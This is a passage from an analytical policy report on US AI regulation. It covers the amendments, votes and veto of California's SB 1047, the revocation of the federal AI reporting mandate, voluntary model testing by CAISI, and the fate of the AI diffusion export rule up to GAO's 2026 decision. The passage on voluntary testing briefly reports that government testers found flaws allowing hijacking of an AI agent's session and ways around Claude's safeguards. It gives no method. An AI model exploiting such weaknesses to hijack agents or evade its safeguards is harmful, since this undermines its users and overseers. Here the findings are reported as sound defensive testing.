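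The Attorney General could have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol and how faithfully the developer had followed it, so the published protocol would also have been evidence in a lawsuit.

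These large penalties would have applied only when a violation caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill's many disclosure duties would have been weakly enforced, because a developer that simply failed to publish its protocol, or reported an incident a week late, would mainly have risked a court order to comply.

### The amendments

The bill was originally much stricter. The March 2024 version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), had no cost test and also covered models that performed as well as those above the compute threshold. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities, and certify its answer under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office. If it could not rule them out, it had to adopt safeguards, and it could not start training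 while an unreasonable risk remained.

By June, Wiener had added the $100 million test, and the safety determination had become an optional exemption from most of the duties. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the state's main business lobby, objected that developers had to know whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, but could only find out by training it. The Assembly privacy committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption. CalChamber is unlikely to have wanted this result, since every covered developer now had to write a protocol and assess its models. The committee also made independent audits compulsory.

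CalChamber also objected to the shutdown duty. Developers of open-source models let anyone download the weights, and they cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The committee limited the duty to copies that the developer controlled.

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024), one of the companies the bill would have covered, sent the Assembly a list of proposed amendments. It wanted the state to require companies to publish a safety protocol and be truthful about it, but not to dictate its contents. Under this proposal, a company with a poor protocol would be more likely to be liable if a catastrophe occurred. The largest changes to the bill came in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, summarises the amendments Wiener accepted.

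| Anthropic's request | Outcome in the final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, but the Government Operations Agency took over its main tasks |
| Publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the division | Done, with full copies for the Attorney General on request |
| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Partly done: no large penalties without harm or imminent threat, but court orders still possible |
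| Count the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care | Done |
| Remove references to perjury | Done |
| Remove public price schedules for models and computing | Done |
| Set a cost floor for fine-tuning | Done, at $10 million |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Refused; the deadline stayed at 72 hours |
| Remove the customer records for clusters | Refused |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Mostly refused; contractors' own duties became lighter |

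The changes closely match Anthropic's list, but other companies also asked for changes. Calvin credited both start-ups and larger companies with the removal of the price schedules, and said the division was dropped because stakeholders feared bureaucratic overhead.

The last three requests in the table concerned disclosure, and Wiener conceded almost nothing on them. Anthropic argued that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people trying to deal with an incident. That is plausible, but a short first notice with details to follow would have addressed this concern. Its argument that the customer records duplicated existing federal requirements was weaker, because the Commerce rule on cloud customers was only a proposal.

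Under the earlier text, developers would have sent full protocols and audit reports to the Frontier Model Division. The August amendments would have let the public read redacted copies. But Wiener also removed the division from the bill without reassigning its task of publishing anonymised incident reports. He replaced this specialist office with the Attorney General's, which may not have had staff who could judge a protocol's quality.

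### Votes, supporters and opponents

The Senate passed the early version 32–1 on 21 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, and two Assembly committees approved the bill 8–0 and 9–1 that summer. Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes as 48–16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30–9 in the Senate the next day. The bill's 30 votes in the 40-seat Senate were enough to override a veto, but its 48 votes in the 80-seat Assembly were six short of the 54 needed.

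Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. It worried that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and that auditors might police vague duties. It also blamed the bill's supporters for much of the opposition, because they had been slow to remove burdens that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

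OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created legal uncertainty, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters about their concerns, and Meta warned that the bill would make California an unfavourable place to develop AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill. Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, wrote on X in August that California should probably pass it.

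Academics were also divided. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed it, mainly because she thought it would harm open-source and academic work.

On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, saying its requirements were premature and duplicated federal efforts. The main federal reporting mandate, under the 2023 executive order, ended five months later.

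Opposition from Democrats in Congress was probably harder for a Democratic governor to dismiss. Eight of California's House Democrats, including Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom on 15 August. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of the eight, asked the Assembly's Speaker to stop the amended bill. They argued that reliable tests for catastrophic risks did not yet exist, so the state had no basis for such a restrictive law. They also feared that developers would stop releasing open models, and that people would download equivalent ones from elsewhere if California restricted them. They said governments should instead control the physical materials needed for weapons.

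Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo liked few parts of the bill, but they supported its whistleblower protections. They also called the new public reporting duties a positive change that would show more of the models' true risks.

### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences. But he objected to the bill's criteria for coverage and to the evidence behind the bill.

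Newsom argued first that a model's size is a poor guide to its risk. He said a smaller, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one or more so, and that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public a "false sense of security". Biological models are a good example. The 2023 executive order set a much lower threshold for them, but SB 1047 had no equivalent.

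In June, the Assembly privacy committee had partly answered the objection that the bill left out small models. It accepted that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous, so it wanted the compute threshold to be adjustable. The threshold also determined only which developers had to assess their models, while the assessment itself covered what a model could do. These points answer the objection well for large general models but not for cheap specialised ones, which the $100 million floor would have excluded even if the agency had changed the compute threshold. Even so, that gap was a reason to extend the bill. After the veto, California had no such assessment duty for models of any size.

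Newsom's second point was that the bill did not consider whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Regulating by use makes sense for a hiring tool or a medical device, where the harm depends on the job the software does. It fits the harms in SB 1047 less well, because a general chatbot that a company uses for customer service may still be able to help someone plan a cyberattack, and a thief who copies its weights can use them for anything. The committee took this view when it wrote that the bill assumed models above the threshold were inherently risky.

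Third, he argued that regulation should follow "empirical evidence and science". He pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance on national security risks, and to his own administration's studies of threats to infrastructure. Wiener answered, as quoted by Engadget, that governments had too often waited for technology to do harm before they acted. The bill required developers to consider the institute's guidance, and required the state's rules for auditors to be consistent with it.

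Newsom's objection was sound where the bill would have required courts to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk, since experts did not agree on how to measure one. But it does not apply to disclosure, because test results, incident reports and audits are the evidence he wanted, and developers held most of it.

On the day of the veto, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The complaint is partly fair. Newsom's position was consistent in principle, since he wanted a law that covered dangerous small models and exempted harmless uses of large ones, but he did not say how a state could identify either without first requiring developers to report on their models.

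### How far lobbying explains the veto

Lobbying clearly changed the bill. Anthropic requested specific amendments in writing, and Wiener made many of them within weeks. The evidence that lobbying also caused the veto is weaker. Newsom acted amid "staunch resistance" from Silicon Valley, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024), and CalChamber (2024) thanked him afterwards, but neither fact shows that the resistance changed his mind.

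The one apparent link between Newsom's veto message and the opponents' material is a shared statistic, which does not show who persuaded him. Newsom wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The same figure appears in a study by Encina Advisors (2024), which CalChamber published and which warned that AI companies might move to other states. The figure came from a *Forbes* list of promising private companies, and the bill's sponsors also used it, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

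Newsom also rejected the argument by OpenAI and the members of Congress that this was a matter for the federal government. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. But he shared the opponents' fear of slowing innovation. That could reflect their influence or the interests of a governor whose state depends on the industry, and he may have had political reasons that he left out of his veto message.

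Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote in May to nine in August, although the bill had become easier on developers in between. The campaign against the bill is a likely cause, but few senators had much reason to resist it as early as May.

### Whether the objections applied to disclosure

Newsom's message did not mention the published protocols, the audits, the incident reports or the whistleblower protections. Only one of his three arguments, the one about size, has much force against them, because the same thresholds decided who had to report. A reader who saw protocols for the largest models might wrongly assume that other models were safe. But that is a much smaller danger than the one Newsom described, and a public list of models without protocols would have reduced it.

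Companies objected to some of the disclosure duties, but mostly to their deadlines and scope. Anthropic wanted whistleblower protection to cover fewer people and asked for more time to report incidents, but it supported the duty to publish a protocol. It noted that 16 companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish similar documents. Wiener likewise said the bill wrote into law what large developers had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. His description fit the protocol requirement better than the audit or liability provisions.

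A California governor can strike individual items from a spending bill but must sign or veto any other bill whole, so Newsom could not keep the parts of SB 1047 that few people opposed. His veto blocked the disclosure duties because Wiener had put them in the same bill as the release ban and the liability rules. In 2025, Wiener put most of the disclosure duties in a separate bill, SB 53, after a working group that Newsom convened had drawn up a framework for regulating the largest models.

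## The revocation of January 2025 and what survived it

President Trump revoked the whole of Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. This ended the federal reporting mandate, although, as with SB 1047, many of the complaints concerned parts unrelated to reporting.

### The case for revocation

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order on his first day back in office (The Washington Times, 2024). The pledge was in the Republican platform by July 2024, according to Fortune (2024). In the platform, the party called the order dangerous and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI (quoted in TIME).

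The complaint about left-wing ideas presumably referred to the order's provisions on discrimination and civil rights. It does not fit section 4.2, which covered training plans, security arrangements and test results. Republicans had other reasons to dislike the order, and the reporting duty was a small part of it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technologies, counted 136 deliverables in the order.

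Some critics attacked the reporting duty itself. At a House hearing in December 2023, reported by Axios (2023), committee chair Cathy McMorris Rodgers said that Biden's use of the Defense Production Act was moving the country towards a system of permission and approval. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser, replied that it was "just an information gathering exercise". Khan was right about the text, since section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to stop a training run or a release. McMorris Rodgers could still reasonably worry that reports would be a first step towards licensing.

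*Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024) gave a House subcommittee a fuller legal argument that March. Chilson argued that the reports fell outside the DPA's purpose, and that the act grants emergency powers when there was no emergency, because American companies already led the world in AI. He also said that Biden had usurped the role of Congress, which was then considering 78 AI bills.

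The emergency argument is weak because the DPA's information provision, as the U.S. Department of Commerce quoted it in the proposed quarterly rule, does not mention an emergency. The argument about Congress depends on the dispute over the act's purpose, because if the DPA covers the reports, Congress has already authorised them.

Subcommittee chair Nancy Mace raised a more practical objection, noting that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before and asking if the department could keep developers' secrets from China. The House Oversight Committee's *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO* (2024) records that none of the three witnesses defended the department's security. But Mace was wrong that companies would have to hand over secrets "on a daily basis". Commerce had sent one survey by then and later proposed quarterly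 reports.

Chilson told the same hearing that companies might limit the size of their models to stay below the reporting threshold. This seems unlikely, because few developers would give up a better model to avoid a little paperwork.

Trade associations also opposed the order. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), which excerpts the opening of a Politico report, describes technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists attacking the reporting duty days before its first deadline. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order put complex burdens on small businesses. The reporting duty did not burden small businesses, because its thresholds were far too high for them to reach.

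Some critics did not object to the reports themselves. Senator Mike Rounds told reporters that he did not doubt Biden's intentions but would rather "do this with legislation". Congress never passed such a law, so revoking the order left no federal reporting duty in its place.

### The case for keeping the reports

The Biden administration mainly argued that the government could not judge national security risks without knowing what the most capable models could do. In June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that the DPA was meant for munitions, and she answered that defence now also includes AI, semiconductors and drones. The exchange appears in a critic's account, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). Her answer justified asking who makes advanced AI but did not explain why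 the DPA should cover every safety test.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called quarterly reports a "good first step" but thought they would be of limited use without more context. TIME cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 75% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats preferred a careful, controlled approach to AI over moving as fast as possible. The poll is weak evidence of support for the reports, because people can favour caution without favouring a reporting requirement.

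The DPA's confidentiality rules also made the reporting requirement harder to defend. The best argument for it would have been a danger officials had found in the companies' reports, but those reports were secret. *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, noted that the public knew little about how the exchanges had worked.

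Revocation mattered more for reporting than for most of the order, because by January 2025 agencies had finished most of the other work Biden had ordered. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said the order's work was complete whether or not Trump rescinded it. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, identified the reporting duty as one major piece that had still been in effect.

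### Two executive orders in four days

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's actions at once. The AI order was 59th on the list. The text opens with complaints about diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, and gives no reason for revoking the AI order.

The White House gave its reasons for the revocation on 23 January, when Trump signed Executive Order 14179. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), a White House fact sheet published that day, described Biden's requirements for companies as onerous and unnecessary but did not specifically mention the reports or estimate their cost. It also said that the new order revoked Biden's, which may be why some law-firm notes cite the wrong order. The revocation was in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148,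 as a note in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* confirms.

Section 5 of Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register (2025), dealt with what agencies had already done under Biden's order. It worked in three steps:

1. Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security had to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the revoked order.
2. They had to identify anything that might obstruct the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI.
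3. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where appropriate and lawful, or propose to do so. If this took time, they had to grant any exemptions the existing rules allowed.

The survey of AI developers and the two proposed rules all fell at least partly within this review. The order required the advisers to begin immediately but set no deadline for finishing and did not require them to publish a list of what they found. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told O'Brien and Parvini that agencies had already frozen work on Biden's AI policies after the January 20 revocation. He was speaking about AI policy in general, so his remark does not show what Commerce did about the reports.

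### What lapsed and what did not

The only reports the Commerce Secretary is known to have demanded under Executive Order 14110 were answers to the January 2024 survey. In September 2024, the law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote that Commerce had already collected initial responses from major developers and computing providers. The rule that Commerce never finished would have required companies to report every quarter. Companies may therefore have had no report due when Trump took office, even though the instruction to collect reports was still in force.

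| Element | After 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Instruction to collect reports from developers and cluster owners | Ended |
| Instruction to make cloud companies report foreign AI training | Ended |
| Proposed quarterly rule | Not withdrawn by the revocation, but never binding |
| DPA power to demand information | Remained, but needs periodic renewal by Congress |
| 2012 order delegating DPA powers to Commerce | Remained |
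| 2021 order on identity checks for foreign cloud customers | Not revoked by either January order |
| Confidentiality of answers already filed | Remained, under the DPA |

Because the DPA and the 2012 delegation remained in force, Commerce could have sent developers another survey in February 2025 without a new executive order. The reports stopped because the new administration did not want them. A later administration could resume the reporting quickly, although developers could then challenge it in court, and no court heard such a challenge in 2024.

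The DPA power has been less secure than this suggests. The information provision expires with most of the act unless Congress renews it, although Mace had complained, in remarks reported by The Washington Times (2024), that Biden's new powers had "no logical sunset". The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list the provision among the act's permanent sections. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, records that the act lapsed from October to November 2025. If the quarterly rule had been in force, it would have lost its legal basis for several weeks because Congress had missed a deadline.

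Congress later extended the act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It probably extended the act again, because Trump invoked another part of it on 22 October to support oil production (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). A stopgap spending law from September may have included the extension. The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* reports that this law extended various expiring powers until 11 December 2026, but does not specify whether the DPA was one of them.

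Trump was unlikely to include the 2021 cloud order in his January revocations, since he had signed it himself. The order rests on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015. In a letter to Congress on 17 March 2025, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump confirmed that this emergency remained in effect. After the revocation, Commerce could still have finished the identity checks under the 2021 order, but it no longer had Biden's instruction to add reports on AI training.

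### The reports already filed

No public record shows whether Commerce told companies to stop reporting. It may not have needed to if every company had already answered the survey and had no further report due. A company with questions outstanding would have needed an answer from the department, but that correspondence would probably have been confidential.

There is also no public record of what Commerce did with the answers it had collected. Neither January order told officials to return or destroy them. Federal law generally bars agencies from destroying records without authorisation from the National Archives, so BIS probably still has them. The DPA's limits on publication did not depend on Biden's order, so revoking the order did not make the answers public.

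The survey answers would have quickly lost value even if officials kept and read them. A company's training plans from early 2024 are of little use for understanding the models it was building in 2026. Information about who held a model's weights, and how well they protected them, also needs regular updates. BIS therefore had good reason to propose quarterly reports, and without them the survey covered only the past.

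### Voluntary testing in 2025

The revocation did not close the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology that tested advanced models. In August 2024 the institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and did not rely on the Defense Production Act.

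On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a break with regulation but kept much of the testing work. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate models for demonstrable risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and examine foreign AI systems.

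OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with CAISI in September 2025. OpenAI said the centre's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An intruder who combined the flaws with another attack could have taken control of the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said American and British government testers had found ways around the safeguards on its Claude models, and that it then strengthened those safeguards.

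The AI Action Plan, which Executive Order 14179 had requested within 180 days, appeared on 23 July 2025. It recommended that CAISI evaluate the most advanced systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers, but it did not propose a new reporting duty for those developers.

The plan was stricter with companies that make synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen. It called for federally funded research institutions to use only suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and for the government to enforce this instead of relying on voluntary assurances. The administration did not explain why voluntary promises were inadequate for DNA suppliers but enough for developers of AI models that might help someone design a biological weapon.

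### What each arrangement gave the government

The voluntary agreements gave officials better evidence about the models they covered than section 4.2 did. Under section 4.2, officials could learn only the results of tests that developers had chosen to run. Under the agreements, CAISI's staff could test a model themselves and look for weaknesses its developer had missed, such as the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which a questionnaire could not have revealed because OpenAI did not know about them.

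The lapsed reporting duty covered more companies than voluntary testing agreements do, and it applied earlier in a model's development. It covered even developers that did not want to cooperate and cluster owners that built no models. Under an agreement to test finished models, officials may learn nothing about a training run still being planned or a data centre that could be used for one.

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations and has no agreement with CAISI. The quarterly rule would have required it to notify BIS before the run began and to answer questions about its security and tests. Under the voluntary system, officials might not hear of the model until the company announces it. The companies that agree to testing are also likely to be those most confident in their precautions, so the government may learn the least about the developers it is most worried about.

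A company that wilfully ignores a DPA demand for information risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, but it can decline a voluntary agreement without legal penalty, although it may lose goodwill or government business. The testing survived the change of president partly because it imposed little on anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to take part, and the new administration could change the institute's name and priorities without having to abolish a legal duty. Trump kept to voluntary review in his June 2026 order on advanced AI.

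## The AI diffusion rule, announced as rescinded but not repealed, 2025 to 2026

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 left the AI diffusion rule in place. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published this export regulation on 15 January 2025, five days before the inauguration. Its main legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department require export licences. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would repeal the rule, but did not do so until November 2026.

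### Country groups and chip caps

The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with some exceptions. According to the operative text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS would normally have approved sales to 18 close allies and refused sales to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of remaining countries at about 120. For these, BIS would have approved licences up to a cap and refused them beyond it. The location of a buyer's headquarters also mattered, so a Chinese company's data centre in France came under the policy for China.

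The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. Counting 8-bit operations gives the same result, so TPP avoided the 2023 order's ambiguity about number formats.

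Each capped country could have received 790 million TPP under licence between 2025 and 2027. In H100s, that is

790,000,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 49,400 chips.

A cluster of that size would have had about half the computing speed that required owners to report under the 2023 order, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. A government could have raised its country's cap to as much as twice its original level by giving the United States security assurances. Buyers of no more than 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence.

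A company could avoid the country cap by becoming a "validated end user", an operator whose data centres BIS had approved in advance. By 2027, a company with approval for one country could have installed 5.064 billion TPP there (about 316,500 H100s), more than six times the country cap, and none of it would have counted toward that cap. Large operators therefore had a strong reason to seek approval, which carried most of the rule's reporting duties.

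Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could get a single approval for data centres in most of the world. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in those 19 countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. BIS could have checked these shares only if the companies reported where all their chips were.

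The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS would normally have refused a licence if the recipient came from outside the 19 countries. Developers who published their weights needed no licence. The threshold would have risen as open models improved, because the rule exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than were needed to match the best open model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have needed no licence.

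### What companies would have reported

All the reports would have gone to BIS, and approved operators would have sent their chip accounts to other agencies as well.

| Who | Information | When |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applicant | Purchase order or contract; total TPP; a separate application for each capped country | With each application; licences would generally have lasted one year |
| Exporter using the exception for small orders | The buyer's signed statement that it was within the yearly limit | Within 30 days of shipping |
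| Exporter using the same exception for a shipment of 3.2 million TPP (200 H100s) | Notice of the shipment | Before shipping |
| Exporter using the exception for allies, once a buyer's total reached 253 million TPP (about 15,800 H100s) | The buyer's promise not to rent the chips to outsiders for training controlled models | Once, before the first export |
| Approved data-centre operator | Chips in stock and dates received; current customers, if the approval was for one country | 15 January and 15 July |
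| Approved data-centre operator | Chips bought, moved, installed and lost, facility by facility | 1 February and 1 August |
| Operator with worldwide approval | Address of each new data centre | 180 days before chips arrived |
| Operator with worldwide approval | Plans to move chips between countries | 60 days before the move |

If a Brazilian company with approval for Brazil had received 5,000 chips in March 2026, it would have had to list the chips and name its customers by 15 July, and account for the chips again by 1 August. If thieves had taken some on the way, it would have had 30 days to tell BIS.

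In its application, the company would already have disclosed details such as its potential customers and any business with the Chinese government or military. It would also have had to explain how it could prove that the chips had not left the country. One method the rule suggested was to time signals between the chips and a nearby secure server, because a quick reply means that the chips cannot be far away. After approval, an independent assessor would have certified the company's security every year, and BIS could have inspected its records on site.

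None of these reports would have described what a model could do. They also covered only exports, so a developer that trained a model in Texas and kept the weights there would have had nothing to report under the diffusion rule, though the quarterly rule would have covered that developer. The customer lists, however, would have come from foreign computing providers that the proposed cloud rule could not reach.

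BIS would also have had a stronger enforcement tool than the modest penalties behind the developer survey. An approved operator that stopped reporting could have lost its approval, and with it the supply of chips its business depended on.

### The security case and its opponents

BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to companies and countries that accepted security conditions, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists intelligence work, weapons development and cyberattacks among the uses of concern. The United States already restricted chip sales to China, but a buyer in a third country could resell chips, or rent computing time on them, to a Chinese company.

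Trade patterns suggest this was a real problem. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips after Washington tightened its controls on China, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them there legally. Inventory reports would have helped BIS notice missing chips, and customer lists would have helped it find Chinese renters. Neither would have caught a smuggler who never sought approval and bought chips through several small companies, each staying below the licence limit.

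Nvidia argued in January 2025 that the rule would restrict technology already found in ordinary gaming computers without making Americans safer. TechRound reported that chip companies expected American suppliers to lose billions of dollars if the rule shut them out of much of the world market. Microsoft, which builds data centres in many of the capped countries, warned that customers there would turn to Chinese suppliers.

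Friendly governments disliked their place in the ranking. The list of 18 allies left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal, as well as Israel, India, Switzerland and Singapore. On the day BIS announced the rule, the European Commission, the EU's executive, objected that it restricted some member states and not others.

These complaints were mostly about the caps, since a cap reduces a chip maker's sales. A six-monthly inventory takes an operator only some staff time. The customer lists were more intrusive, because a foreign bank or ministry might avoid a data centre that had to name it to the American government. BIS could have dropped the caps and kept the reports, but few foreign operators would then have had a reason to seek approval and accept the reporting duties that came with it.

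### The announcement of 13 May 2025

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and that officials would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS promised a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and, later, a replacement. It argued that the original rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

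BIS "announced" a rescission in the web version of its release and "initiated" one in the PDF version, dated a day earlier. "Initiated" was more accurate, because BIS had not changed the regulation. The difference was easy to miss, and Nextgov/FCW, a news site for federal technology officials, used the headline *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

Comments on the rule were also due on 15 May, so BIS announced its decision before the comment period closed. The Federal Register lists 67 comments on the rule, compared with 522 on the cloud rule.

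BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that companies now had to do more checks to keep sensitive AI technology from American adversaries. So the government had given up the reports it would have received but still expected exporters to investigate their customers.

### The replacement withdrawn in March 2026

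The government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda included a replacement rule on sharing AI technology with "trusted U.S. partners", according to Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework*. BIS's press release had announced the end of the whole diffusion rule, but BIS wrote in the agenda that it intended to rescind "portions" of the rule's changes, so companies could not tell which duties might survive.

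BIS was able to change its chip regulations during this period. In January 2026, it opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved customers in China, as Trump had promised the month before. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted at the time that BIS had still not formally rescinded the diffusion rule.

On 26 February 2026 the White House office that reviews regulations received a final rule from BIS called "AI Action Plan Implementation". Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) identified it as the diffusion rule's successor under a new title. Commerce withdrew the new rule in March, which left the diffusion rule in the Code of Federal Regulations with no replacement under review.

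### GAO's decision of 12 May 2026

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the press release was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. Commerce sent GAO its arguments on 30 January 2026, and GAO issued decision B-337935 on 12 May, about a year after the announcement.

GAO treated the planned repeal and the refusal to enforce as separate actions. It found that the planned repeal was not final because Commerce still had to go through a rulemaking, and GAO knew of no steps Commerce had taken toward one. Congress therefore had nothing to review yet.

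The non-enforcement policy met the definition of a rule because Commerce had issued a statement that covered everyone subject to the diffusion rule, applied to the future and changed official policy. Commerce raised two main objections to this conclusion.

Commerce's first argument was that the policy was only an early step towards repeal. It relied on *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 case in which a federal appeals court held that an agency action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO replied that this test determines when someone can sue an agency, not when Congress can review a rule. In 2024, GAO had treated another agency's draft guidance as unfinished, but that agency had asked for comments and planned to revise the text. Commerce had told its staff to stop enforcing the rule and identified no process that might change that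 instruction.

Commerce also argued that it was using its ordinary enforcement discretion. It cited two GAO decisions on immigration, one about a Justice Department policy of prosecuting every illegal entry and the other about the end of a programme that sent migrants to Mexico to await hearings. GAO answered that immigration statutes had set the rights and duties in those cases, and the agencies had not changed them. The diffusion rule itself created the duties at issue here, GAO said, and Commerce was acting as if it had already repealed them.

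The act exempts rules about an agency's own procedures if they do not substantially affect outsiders. To decide whether this exemption applied, GAO consulted its January 2026 decision about the National Credit Union Administration, which regulates member-owned lenders. The regulator had used a press statement to end a requirement that some credit unions report their income from overdraft and bounced-payment fees. The regulator wanted to encourage credit unions to charge such fees when appropriate. GAO had found that ending the reports substantially affected credit unions and the customers who might pay the fees.

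GAO applied the same reasoning to the diffusion rule, because the non-enforcement policy suspended the rule's licensing and reporting duties. It also quoted Commerce's claim that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". By this logic, a federal agency that drops a disclosure duty by press release generally has to send the release to Congress, even if the only immediate effect is that companies stop filing.

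A 2024 GAO decision is harder to reconcile with this one. GAO found that the Education Department did not need to submit a 12-month pause in penalties for missed student-loan payments, because borrowers still owed the money and interest continued to accrue. Commerce could argue that its case was similar, since exporters' duties under the diffusion rule also remained in the regulations. GAO's distinction is still reasonable, because the Education Department told borrowers to keep paying and set an end date, while Commerce gave exporters no reason to expect that they would ever have to comply. An agency that wanted to avoid GAO's objection could presumably announce a temporary pause and say that the duty continued.

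GAO could not order Commerce to submit the policy or to enforce the diffusion rule. Congress could have passed a resolution against the policy, but none appears to have taken effect, since BIS wrote in November 2026 that the rule "has never been enforced".

### What exporters risked

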